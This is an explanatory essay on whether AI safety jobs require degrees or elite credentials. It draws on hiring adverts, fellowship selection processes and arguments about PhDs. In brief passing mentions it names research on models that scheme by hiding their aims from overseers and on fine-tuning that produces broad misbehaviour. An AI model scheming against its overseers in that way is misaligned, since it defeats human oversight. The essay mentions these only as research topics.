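# Whether a degree or elite credentials are needed to work in AI safety

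## The jobs, and what AI companies ask for in writing

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their developers never intended. Much of the work is technical. Researchers run experiments on AI models to find out how they fail, and engineers build the software that the experiments and safeguards depend on. Governance staff study and draft the laws, standards and company policies that AI developers work under. Operations staff handle recruitment, money, offices and events.

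The largest AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own safety teams. Some smaller organisations work only on safety. METR and Redwood Research are non-profits. METR measures what AI models can do without human help, and Redwood does technical safety research. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Apollo used to be a non-profit too, but it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). Universities and governments also employ safety researchers.

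Technical jobs are usually titled either research scientist, which leans towards choosing and designing research, or research engineer, which leans towards building and running it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours draws a similar line in *AI safety technical research* between research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and contributors, who carry them out. In practice the titles overlap. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that its engineers do lots of research and that every one of its papers has engineers among the authors. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe every position on Google DeepMind's safety team as "member of technical staff", though some people lean more towards one role than the other. The title still matters to applicants because the degree a Google DeepMind advert asks for mostly depends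 on it.

### Three questions, and what a credential is

"Do I need a degree?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does the employer require a degree, so that an applicant without one is ineligible?
- Does a degree improve the chances of someone who could apply without it?
- Does studying for the degree make a person better at the work?

Job adverts are good evidence of who can apply, weak evidence of who gets hired, and almost no evidence of whether a doctorate makes someone better at research. A company might accept applications from anyone and still hire mostly people with doctorates. A doctorate might also teach someone to do research well even if the employer doesn't care about the certificate itself.

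A bachelor's degree is a first university degree, typically three or four years of mostly taught courses. A PhD is a research degree in which the student does original work under a supervisor. 80,000 Hours says it takes four to six years and thinks the main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, which is why it treats the PhD as close to the default for future research leads. An elite university adds prestige to either degree but is not a further level of study. A computer science graduate from a little-known college meets a bachelor's degree requirement as well as one from Stanford does. None of the employers in the table below names a university in its stated minimum, so if pedigree has an effect, it comes later, when someone compares CVs.

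### Anthropic's company minimum and its teams' wishes

Anthropic says on its careers page that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, but also that about half had no earlier experience of machine learning (the technique behind current AI models) and that "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". It advises applicants to put any interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or contributions to open-source software at the top of their resumes.

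People with doctorates are a small minority of adults in any country, so the PhD figure means they are heavily over-represented at Anthropic. But the company gives no matching figure for its applicants, so nobody can tell whether the PhD helped these people get in or whether people drawn to research tend to have one. The figure also covers all technical staff, including those who build and train the models, and may not hold for the safety teams. The word "plenty" doesn't specify how many.

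The company's adverts are more exact. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted on 30 June, describes a job running experiments on how to understand and steer powerful AI systems. It lists "Formal certifications or education credentials" among the things candidates need not have, but further down it sets a minimum education of "Bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience". The two passages are consistent only if a person without a degree can qualify on experience alone.

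The June wording is also looser than an older one. In the undated *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* on its own site, Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree "in a related field or equivalent experience". In the June version, applicants can show the field through coursework, training or professional experience, which should help a history graduate who has worked in machine learning for five years. Beyond this, the team mostly wants practical experience: significant software or research engineering experience, some empirical AI research, and some familiarity with safety research. It lists published papers only among the things that strong candidates "may also" have. On the application form from late 2025, Anthropic invited applicants to link to their most relevant piece of work and required three project ideas. The form had no separate question about education, but applicants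 had to supply a resume or LinkedIn profile, which would normally show whether they had a degree.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* posting, also undated, is for work on the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. The first item under "Qualifications" is an "Advanced degree (MS or PhD)" in computer science, machine learning or a related field. Preferred experience is listed separately, so the advanced degree appears to be a requirement. But the logistics section of the same page repeats the usual minimum of a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

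The two lines probably have different sources. In a July notice for its fellowship programme, Anthropic (2026) presents the bachelor's-or-equivalent line as one of its general policies for full-time roles. The list of qualifications higher up presumably reflects what a particular team is hoping for. If so, company policy does not rule out a candidate for the pre-training job who has no master's degree, but the team will probably notice the lack of one.

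In that notice, Anthropic also states that its education policy for full-time staff does not apply to participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The program pays people to do four months of mentored research, and Anthropic offers places to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience". In earlier cohorts, between 25% and 50% of fellows later received a full-time offer.

### Scientist and engineer at Google DeepMind

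Google DeepMind's written minimum requirements vary a lot by job title. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a London post advertised on 23 July, requires a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related software engineering field, "or equivalent practical experience". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Applicants also need three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and experience working with research teams.

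Research scientist jobs ask for a higher degree. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 10 June for a job in California, requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years in machine learning and language modelling, and at least one scientific publication in the field. Seniority explains part of the gap, and probably most of the six years, but it doesn't seem to explain the PhD. Eight days later the company posted *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026), which asks for only two years of AI research but still for a PhD in politics, philosophy, economics, law or another of several subjects, or equivalent practical experience. So a PhD can be the named standard for work on society and institutions as well as for work on the models.

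In an undated, older-looking advert for *Research Scientist, Alignment*, Google DeepMind also asked for a PhD or equivalent practical experience. But in the paragraph above that requirement, it described its research scientists as having come from "PhDs, Post-docs or Professorships", so it was plainly picturing an academic. In a 2025 advert for *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness*, the company looked for a PhD and a strong publication record, and offered no alternative to the degree.

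Google lists minimum and preferred qualifications separately in its job postings. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 7 April, requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus five years of software development, three years of testing, maintaining or launching software products, and one year of software design and architecture. A master's degree or PhD appears only under preferred qualifications. Someone with the experience but no doctorate is therefore eligible, though at a slight disadvantage to someone who has both.

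Farquhar and Shah, who run the AGI safety team, describe their needs differently and mention no degree. They want people who are serious about extreme risks from AI, show initiative and work well with others. They say some of the roles depend more on engineering skill than on research experience. Their team screens CVs together with a two-paragraph note from the applicant, then holds a short interview and, for those who pass, about four longer ones. Applicants may use coding agents (AI programs that write and run code) in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most who choose not to use them to fail. These descriptions don't show how screeners judge a CV that lists no degree.

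### OpenAI and the smaller organisations

OpenAI says in its *Interview guide*, "We are not credential-driven", but its adverts for safety jobs vary in how they treat degrees. In *Researcher, Alignment*, undated but online in November 2026, OpenAI lists a "PhD or equivalent experience in research" under a heading about who might thrive in the role, so it describes a good fit rather than a minimum. In *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, an advert for a senior post dated 29 April 2026, OpenAI calls a PhD, master's degree or equivalent experience "nice to have but not required". Candidates for that post should still have four or more years in safety, security or related research and a strong record, which can consist of publications, open-source projects or important internal work.

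Two other adverts don't mention a degree. One is *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, about whether people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. The other is *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, for which OpenAI doesn't ask for earlier safety work either. But for a job in robustness and safety training, OpenAI's *Researcher* advert lists "a Ph.D. or other degree" among its requirements, with no alternative based on experience. Taken literally, this would exclude someone with twenty years of self-taught research but no degree, even though a bachelor's degree would be enough. OpenAI probably didn't intend this as policy, and each team probably writes its own list. If so, applicants learn more from the particular advert than from the company's general philosophy.

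The smaller organisations put less weight on degrees in their written requirements and more on watching people work. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that may include a coding screen, interviews, take-home work tests (tasks that resemble the job, judged on the result) and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for the tests and the trial, subject to visa and other restrictions. Its March 2026 advert for researchers, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, begins its requirements with a strong knowledge of the relevant literature and of good research practice. An advert for a cloud infrastructure engineer from the same month required eight years of professional experience and named no degree (METR, 2026). Redwood Research looks only for a deep interest in AI safety and good communication in its operations jobs, and adds machine learning and software experience for technical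 jobs.

Apollo Research is the most explicit. Its key requirements in *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) began: "We don't require a formal background or industry experience and welcome self-taught candidates." It kept the sentence in a 2026 advert, *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, where candidates take a take-home test of about two and a half hours and have three technical interviews close to the actual work. But for a governance researcher, Apollo Research asked for at least six years of work experience and a record of substantial research, giving a relevant PhD thesis as one example of such a record.

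### What "or equivalent experience" commits an employer to

Most of the minimum degree requirements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain an equivalent-experience clause, which accepts practical experience in place of the degree. The clause guarantees only that applicants without the degree are eligible if someone at the company judges their experience to be equivalent.

Neither company specifies in its adverts how many years of experience can stand in for a bachelor's degree or which kinds of work count, so two screeners could reasonably disagree about four years of building websites. Staff elsewhere in the 80,000 Hours material have given informal tests. A Google DeepMind team said it would probably interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, and an Anthropic hiring manager would interview anyone who could add a complex feature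 to a major machine learning library within a few weeks. Both tests date from before coding agents could do much of that work, so the times are out of date, but the kind of evidence is probably still relevant.

The clause also applies only to the requirement it appears in. Google DeepMind's research engineers need three years of experience whether or not they have a degree, and the company doesn't state whether the same three years can count towards both the experience requirement and the degree requirement. For the senior scientist post, practical experience can replace the PhD but not the publication. Experience equivalent to a PhD is also much harder to get than experience equivalent to a bachelor's degree. OpenAI asks for "equivalent experience in research", so years of ordinary programming would be a weak substitute.

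An applicant who qualifies through experience may still be competing with fifty people who have doctorates, and the clause doesn't cover how a hiring manager chooses among them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for one, puts demonstrated work first. The clause also binds only the employer, and immigration authorities apply their own rules.

However, employers often interpret their own requirements more loosely than applicants do. Anthropic urges people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, and METR would rather review more applications than miss someone promising. Employers may still consider someone who falls slightly short of the minimums below.

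| Employer | Role | Stated minimum | Date of advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research engineer / scientist, alignment | Bachelor's degree or equivalent mix of education, training and experience | 30 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research engineer, pre-training | MS or PhD under "Qualifications"; bachelor's degree or equivalent experience under "Logistics" | Undated |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, AGI safety and alignment | Bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience; three years' experience; work with research teams | 23 July 2026 |
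| Google DeepMind | Senior staff research scientist, Gemini safety | PhD or equivalent practical experience; six years' experience; one publication | 10 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, alignment | No formal minimum; PhD or equivalent research experience describes a good fit | Undated; online November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, misalignment research | No degree required; four or more years' experience and a strong research record describe a good fit | 29 April 2026 |
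| METR | Cloud infrastructure engineer | Eight years' experience and specific technical skills; no degree named | March 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Technical staff | Machine learning and software experience; no degree named | Undated |
| Apollo Research | Research scientist / engineer, science of scheming | No formal background or industry experience required | 2026 |

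## The case that demonstrated work counts for more

Much of the case for judging people by their work comes from Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models' internal workings to explain their behaviour. Nanda has a bachelor's degree and no PhD, and he admits that this biases him. But he also knows the question from the employer's side, because he hires researchers, and he had mentored about 50 newcomers by 2025.

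### Evidence that is hard to fake

Nanda argues that hiring managers have to choose people after seeing very little of them, while every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit. Managers therefore look for evidence that an unsuitable person would struggle to produce. Good public research, such as a paper, a blog post or code that anyone can check, provides this evidence because a person has to pick a question, run experiments, interpret the results and finish. If the record is good enough, Nanda thinks interviewers may do little more than look for warning signs and confirm that the applicant can code.

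Nanda argues that it doesn't matter whether an author was at a prestigious university or working alone, because readers can check the work itself. He told 80,000 Hours that a paper is a "portable credential", provided people have enough time to realise the work is good. Busy people often don't, so they fall back on rules of thumb, such as paying more attention to someone with a PhD from a prestigious lab. So even on Nanda's account, pedigree helps to win readers, though it adds little once someone has read the work.

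Papers don't demonstrate every skill Nanda's team needs, either. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons the team turns down promising researchers. The skill they lack is working in a huge codebase that hundreds of people are changing at once, which is hard to learn outside a large technology company. He thinks an exceptional researcher can make up for lacking it.

Nanda lists four forms of public output, roughly in order of effort:

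- A blog post is the simplest. It can go on a personal site or on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish.
- A paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, looks more like research to outsiders and takes little extra work if the blog post was already good. A first-time author needs an endorsement from someone who has posted several papers there.
- A workshop paper goes through peer review for a small event at a major machine learning conference. The bar is much lower than for the conference itself.
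- A conference paper is machine learning's equivalent of an article in a top journal.

He thinks newcomers overestimate how good an arXiv or workshop paper has to be. Conferences have a fairly high bar but unreliable reviewing, and people in mechanistic interpretability care less about peer review than most academics do. Newcomers submitting to a conference generally need a collaborator who knows the academic conventions, so conference papers are the hardest kind of output to produce from outside a university.

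Nanda's advice on emailing strangers follows the same reasoning. The recipient may stop reading at any point, so the sender should open with the most impressive facts about themselves and ask for something small. A degree or a post at a known lab can be one of those facts, but Nanda often finds a contribution to a useful open-source library or a particular paper more interesting than a lab affiliation. He suggests writing to a paper's first author, who is more likely to have time than the famous author listed last.

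### Leaving university early

Nanda sees a PhD as a place to learn research from someone better at it, and thinks people wrongly assume that they have to finish. In his view, a student who gets a research job at a serious organisation should take it if they expect it to go better than the PhD. The student can often take a year's leave of absence before quitting the PhD, in case the job goes badly. Nanda thinks the choice of supervisor or manager usually matters more than the choice between university and industry, and that the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. He grants that a PhD can be the better place to learn to set one's own research agenda.

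Nanda acted on this view when he persuaded Josh Engels to drop out of an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team at Google DeepMind. Engels's case is good evidence that he didn't need to finish the degree, but much weaker evidence that people can skip the PhD altogether, because he had been doing strong research while enrolled in one. Nanda had also mentored him and knew his work first-hand, which made him a less risky hire than an unknown applicant with equally good papers.

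Chris Olah is the best-known example of someone with no degree. According to 80,000 Hours, he left university to help defend an acquaintance against bogus criminal charges, began doing machine learning research on his own, and eventually got an internship at Google Brain, then a leading AI research group. He later worked on interpretability at Anthropic, where he offered Nanda a job.

Olah did have help from a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue their own projects instead of university. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalls that the adults in his life accepted his choice only once he had $100,000 to work with, and that unusual choices are much easier after a third party has endorsed them. The fellowship was itself a non-academic credential. Timing probably mattered too. Nanda attributes most of his own success to luck,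 including entering interpretability when the field was tiny and a newcomer could quickly become one of its most experienced people. Hundreds of people now work in the field.

### How fellowships test people

Nanda takes on most of his mentees through MATS, a non-profit that runs one of the best-known research fellowships. His selection process shows what hiring on demonstrated work involves.

In the round that closed in August 2025, applicants chose a problem in mechanistic interpretability, worked on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and sent Nanda a write-up of what they had learned. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary, and there was no limit on general study beforehand. He looked for a sensible choice of problem, technical skill, clear writing and scepticism, and his ideal application taught him something new. Applicants could submit older work, but he held it to a higher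 standard.

About 32 people then entered a paid five-week online phase. They spent the first three weeks part-time on study and small projects, and the last two full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight of them, largely based on the sprint, for 12 weeks of paid research in Berkeley, where each pair wrote a paper and met with him for an hour and a half a week. He planned the same five-week phase for about 32 people in the next round, according to DMANET's mailing-list notice *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

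Nanda does admit people with little previous work in the field. In one 2025 cohort, five of his eight scholars had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. By halfway through the programme, some had helped to explain why training a model to write flawed code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. But he calls his judgements of applicants "super noisy".

MATS as a whole uses more standardised tests. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS asked all applicants to describe their background, answer some written questions, name two referees and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who got through on the empirical track, which is for people who run experiments on models, then took assessments of technical skill and research taste (judgement about what is worth investigating). The coding test alone takes three to five hours. Mentors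 then ranked applicants, often after giving their own interviews and work tests.

The only personal requirement in MATS's *Frequently asked questions* is that applicants be at least 18 when the programme starts. But in January 2026 MATS described its ideal technical applicant as someone with research experience "generally at a postgraduate level", though it encouraged people who fell short to apply anyway. Someone without a degree is therefore eligible, but competes with people who have had years at university to get that experience.

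The same announcement describes a stage where credentials should matter very little. Fellows who want another six to 12 months of funding need their mentor's endorsement and go through a double-blind review, in which reviewers judge the work from the first 12 weeks without knowing who did it.

MATS also runs a Residency for longer and more independent projects. MATS says it assesses the quality of applicants' work, "not the titles or credentials on your CV", and that they don't need a PhD, a research job title or a long list of publications. The form asks for their highest degree, but MATS says this is mostly for logistics and that reviewers don't assess it. Applicants submit one sample of their best work and a plan, and name two referees. If the best work is confidential, the referees can vouch for it, which helps people in companies and governments who can't publish what they do. Residents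 from the current intake start in early 2027, so nobody can yet check whether the people chosen match MATS's description.

Similarly, Anthropic says its Fellows Program cares much more about whether someone can carry out research than about credentials, and that applicants don't need a PhD or published papers. It names physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity among the backgrounds of successful fellows, so some quantitative training seems to be usual. Fellows choose from projects pitched by Anthropic's researchers and aim to produce something public, such as a paper. Some governance fellowships test applicants directly. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, applicants start with a written submission, and those who progress take a 20-minute automated assessment, a paid work test and an interview.

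These programmes are selective despite their open entry terms. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship for AI safety research and policy careers, typically accepts about 3% and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. Some are less selective. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, by the blogger yeedrag (2025), gives a rate of about 18% for one cohort of SPAR, another mentored research programme, though the rate varied a lot by project.

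### What happened to the people selected

Many fellows end up in the field. In August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni. It said 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. Of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored by 2025, seven were working at frontier AI companies, and others had gone into government. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from it, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time.

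These figures show that the fellowships are a route into AI safety jobs, but not how much the fellowships helped. A programme that takes the most promising 5% of its applicants picks people who might have found safety work anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, but none of these organisations gives figures for them.

The outcomes also aren't split by degree. Fellows with doctorates and fellows without degrees may have had very different outcomes or the same ones, so a person without a degree can't infer their own chances after the programme from MATS's 75%.

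Part of what fellows gain may be a new credential. Nanda says that references are mostly useless to hiring managers who don't know the referee, because referees routinely exaggerate, especially in the US. A MATS mentor often knows the people who are hiring, so the mentor's reference counts for more. MATS suggests that people who mainly want a "resume signal" look elsewhere, but employers may still treat a place on the programme as one.

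### Who can afford to do the work

The obvious objection is that applicants usually have to fund this work themselves at first. Nanda's plan for learning mechanistic interpretability begins with up to a month of full-time study, or about 200 hours, followed by two to four weeks of small practice projects before anything ambitious. Someone with a job and ten spare hours a week would need about 20 weeks for the first stage alone.

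Applying takes time as well. yeedrag spent 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on questions for particular mentors, and didn't get a place. Nanda's task takes at least 12 hours. He tries to make it worthwhile for people he rejects, and some have told him they enjoyed it so much they decided on a research career. Still, a parent may give up two weekends to do it and be rejected. Nanda also warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for the five-week phase.

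MATS pays participants a reasonable $1,600 a week and covers housing, travel and weekday meals. Before they join, it points people to funders such as Coefficient Giving, Manifund and the Foresight Institute, which can pay for independent research or time to build skills. Some grantmakers want to back newcomers. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, written by one grantmaker, calls $25,000 very well spent if it moves one person from making AI more capable to working on alignment.

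But grantmakers also have to decide whom to trust, and they probably look for about the same evidence as employers. So people tend to live on savings during their first project or do it in the evenings, whereas PhD students are at least paid while they learn, even if badly. Judging people by their work is fairer to those who never had the chance to attend a famous university, but it still favours people who can afford a few months without a salary.

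### When AI can write the application

The other, newer objection is that Nanda's argument depends on good public work being hard to fake, and AI has made parts of it easy. A language model can now write the code for an experiment, plot the results and turn them into a fluent paper, even if the applicant understands little of it. Nanda had noticed the start of this by 2025. He wrote that an intelligent comment on a researcher's paper was no longer such a good sign that the sender of a cold email had made an effort, but he thought a link to the sender's own research building on the paper still was. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so such a link is probably a weaker sign now too.

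Selectors have responded in different ways. MATS forbids fellowship applicants to use language models for any part of their application unless a form or work test explicitly allows it. It monitors for their use and may disqualify applicants who break the rule. *Winter 2026*, MATS's page for the previous winter's programme, has the same wording. For the Residency, however, MATS welcomes AI help if applicants disclose it, and reviewers consider it when judging how far an application reflects the person's own thinking.

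MATS itself also seems to use AI in selecting applicants. According to an analysis that MATS (2026) appears to have published on a separate website, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and a language model graded the first screen. The model also recommended for or against each applicant for each mentor's stream, but mentors made their own decisions (MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*). The organisers ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and stored a score for each answer (MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*).

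Anthropic has become more permissive about AI use in job applications. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which used to ban it, would let candidates polish their materials with its model Claude after writing the first draft themselves. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* still rules out having Claude write the answers, and allows no AI in live interviews unless the company says otherwise. Google DeepMind's safety team, by contrast, expects candidates to use coding agents in its engineering interviews. Similarly, Nanda strongly recommended using language models in his 2025 selection because he wanted to see how well people would do research with the tools they would actually use, but he rejected write-ups that read like careless AI output.

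A detector like Pangram can flag prose that a model probably wrote, but it can't show whether the applicant understood the experiment or helped choose it. To find that out, a selector has to question the applicant, watch them work for a while, as Nanda does in his two-week sprint, or ask someone who has supervised them. This takes a lot of time, so selectors can do it only for a shortlist, and they need a faster way to draw up that list. If write-ups become less useful for this, selectors may rely more on the rule of thumb that Nanda described and look first at where someone studied.

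## The case that degrees and elite universities still matter

Looking first at where someone studied would be reasonable if people with degrees did better research. Some experienced people in AI safety think they do, at least for certain jobs, but they disagree about how much of the difference comes from the degree itself.

### What a PhD is supposed to teach

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, is the fullest defence of the PhD. It mostly reflects the opinions of Gleave, who has a PhD in AI from Berkeley and so may be biased in the opposite direction to Nanda. Despite the broad title, the three recommend a PhD mainly as the best default for people who want to become research leads. They don't recommend one for most other jobs in the field, and they say a would-be engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team.

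Some people recommend a PhD mainly for the feedback. Testing a research idea can take six months, so someone working alone finds out about twice a year whether their ideas are any good. An experienced supervisor can often see straight away that an idea is a dead end and explain why, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets a judgement every week. After a few years, the student can predict what the supervisor will say and has started to disagree with some of it. A PhD also comes with three to five years of more or less guaranteed funding, enough to try two or more risky research agendas.

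Gleave and colleagues think the alternatives are usually worse. Independent researchers struggle to find a mentor, and most people need at least an hour with one every other week. Engineers at AI companies mostly carry out other people's ideas. Safety non-profits often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well. The essay doesn't assess fellowships, which is a significant gap. Nanda's weekly meetings with his MATS pairs are well above the minimum of an hour every other week, although they last for months rather than years.

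Nanda accepts part of the case. He thinks a PhD gives students practice in setting an agenda and is one of the only ways to spend years on a niche topic that no company would fund. But he also warns that students give up four to six years of direct experience in industry, earn terrible pay, and risk having a supervisor who makes their lives miserable. He also thinks the pressure to publish discourages academics from admitting the limitations of their work.

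*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, uses feedback as an argument against doing a PhD. Projects there took months or years, students often worked alone, and they might see their supervisor, who might not be an expert on their topic, once a week. The writer also found that academics lack the computing power for some experiments and don't hear which safety problems are urgent inside AI companies. When asked about computing power, the writer called the shortage a medium-sized problem, since academics can often show that an idea works on a small model.

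The two essays largely agree that a good place to learn is one where you get frequent criticism from someone who knows the subject. They disagree about how likely a PhD student is to get it, and neither has data on that. But an applicant can find out whether a particular supervisor provides it by talking privately to that supervisor's current students, as both essays and Nanda recommend.

A commenter on Gleave's essay objected more harshly that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud. Someone defending the essay agreed that such labs exist and that students should avoid them, but argued that even a mediocre PhD drills people in basics such as comparing a method against a simple baseline, repeating a run with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. They said safety researchers with neither a PhD nor close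 mentoring often skip these steps, but admitted that PhD admissions might be picking people who would have become good researchers anyway. Someone without a PhD can learn all three habits from a textbook or a careful colleague, but has to realize they lack them.

Gleave and colleagues say that it takes around five years to become a research lead, and that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within five years. They wrote that in March 2024, and a student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish in about 2032. A commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* answered that if a PhD makes someone's research three times as good, it may be worth having half as long to do it. That would give one and a half times the total value, but the threefold gain is a guess, and the calculation treats late research as worth as much as early research.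 Another commenter pointed out that PhD students spend most of their time on research, so a student whose thesis is about AI safety loses much less time than one who studies something unrelated.

Older advice favored a PhD more firmly. Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, was interviewed in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He recommended a machine learning PhD to anyone in a position to get one, mainly because his team couldn't find enough people who had that training and also wanted to work on safety. He said that employers usually required a PhD for researchers but not for research engineers, and that people who went independent early tended not to do very well. But he also said that a PhD "is not actually the thing we care about", and that employers wanted the skills that usually came with it.

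There are now more ways to get those skills. MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, almost four years after the interview. Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which accepts experience in place of even a bachelor's degree in its current alignment advert. Jones, an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company had no machine learning PhDs at the time of an early survey and had hired two since. He warned that Anthropic was unusual. Many of its early staff also had doctorates in other subjects, such as physics or mathematics. So Leike's advice to get a PhD in machine learning specifically is now more dated than his view that researchers need long research training of some kind.

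### Why busy people filter by credentials

A PhD could help an applicant even if it taught them nothing, because busy people use it as a quick way to judge others. Nanda gets more email than he can answer, so he wants strangers to begin their emails with their most impressive facts. He admitted to 80,000 Hours that sorting people this way is "incredibly noisy and annoying".

Employers can also miss skilled applicants who lack credentials. In an older forum discussion, a safety researcher at DeepMind disputed the company's reputation for caring about credentials. The researcher said that interviews tested skill and that DeepMind would be happy to hire self-taught people as research engineers, though probably not as research scientists. But not every applicant got an interview, so the company might have been rejecting some self-taught people before they could show what they knew. A recommendation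 from an insider would fix that, and good public work could too. The researcher recalled a blog post by Matthew Rahtz that was easily enough to earn an interview and most of what was needed for an offer.

The same researcher thought that people with PhDs were usually better at leading research projects, and that choosing leaders purely on merit would produce about the same mix of people. Someone else in the discussion knew of a person without a PhD who left Google Brain, partly because it was restrictive, and then led a team at a rival company. If the researcher is right, filtering by PhD is crude but roughly accurate. The person who left Google Brain is only one case, and even an accurate filter would exclude a few people like that.

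Research on hiring in general suggests that years of education only weakly predict job performance. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. In a well-known 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter put years of education at about 0.10 and work-sample tests at 0.54. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that reviews of this kind had inflated many of the figures. Employers can only measure the performance of people they hired, who are more alike than the applicants were, and earlier researchers had overcorrected for this. Their revised figure for work-sample tests was 0.33, and structured interviews ranked highest at 0.42. Other psychologists, including Oh, Le and Roth in 2023, replied that Sackett's team had gone too far in advising against such corrections. Even at 0.33, work-sample tests predict performance much better than years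 of education do. But years of education, measured across all sorts of jobs, tell us little about the value of a research degree in the subject of the job. These results are therefore stronger evidence against using degrees as a general filter than against preferring a machine learning PhD for machine learning research.

Companies can also remove a degree requirement and go on hiring the same kinds of people. A 2024 study by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, looked at large American firms that had removed one. In the affected jobs, the share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Around 45% of the firms changed their adverts but made no real difference to whom they hired, while 37% did change their hiring. Few of these jobs were related to AI research, but the study is still a good reason not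 to treat the equivalent-experience clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as proof that many people get in through them.

An employer can ignore degrees and still care about pedigree. A machine learning engineer who interviews candidates wrote in another forum thread that a new PhD suggested someone who could search the literature well but might only ever have written rushed code for a paper. Four years at OpenAI would impress this interviewer much more, partly because of what OpenAI had achieved and how few people worked there. That is still a judgement based on a name on a CV, and a job at OpenAI may be harder to get than a doctorate. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that mid-to-high-tier PhD programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations. It also says that professors need the credential itself, and that it can add credibility in governance work and may help people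 get promoted in some organisations.

### Redwood Research and the lack of senior scientists

In 2023 several people writing anonymously as "Omega" posted a long critique of Redwood Research. *Linkpost Critiques of Redwood Research* lists a lack of senior machine learning staff first among the critique's four main complaints. Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher at the time had spent four years at OpenAI, which Omega considered comparable to the experience of a new PhD graduate. The chief executive had a doctorate, but it was in physics.

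Omega blamed this inexperience for a failed project in which Redwood tried to train a language model on difficult examples until it would never write a passage in which someone got hurt. The model still failed on ordinary prompts picked at random. Omega called the failure unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems with image classifiers. It thought a better literature review or a few conversations with specialists could have saved a lot of time and money. Omega also criticised Redwood for bringing in 30 to 50 junior people for a later interpretability programme without enough experienced mentors.

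Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that anyone can tell a convincing story afterwards about why an ambitious project was bound to fail. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He also rated Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, above most people with machine learning PhDs, though weaker on experiments, and some of Omega's contributors raised their opinion of Shlegeris as a result. Steinhardt's advisory role meant he was not neutral, but his first point is a good one. To answer it, Omega would need to compare Redwood's failure rate with that of equally ambitious groups led by senior scientists, and the critique has no such comparison.

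Omega defended the focus on PhDs by noting that many AI labs expected research scientists to have one. Another commenter, almost certainly Nanda, answered that many of these requirements are "gatekeeping nonsense". He wrote that a PhD teaches useful skills but is only an OK proxy for them, and that he would think notably more of someone who had gone straight from a bachelor's degree to four years at a top AI lab than of a new PhD. He thought standard machine learning experience isn't that helpful in interpretability and can even teach bad habits, but he agreed that Redwood should put more weight on hiring people with machine learning experience, especially for projects like the one that failed.

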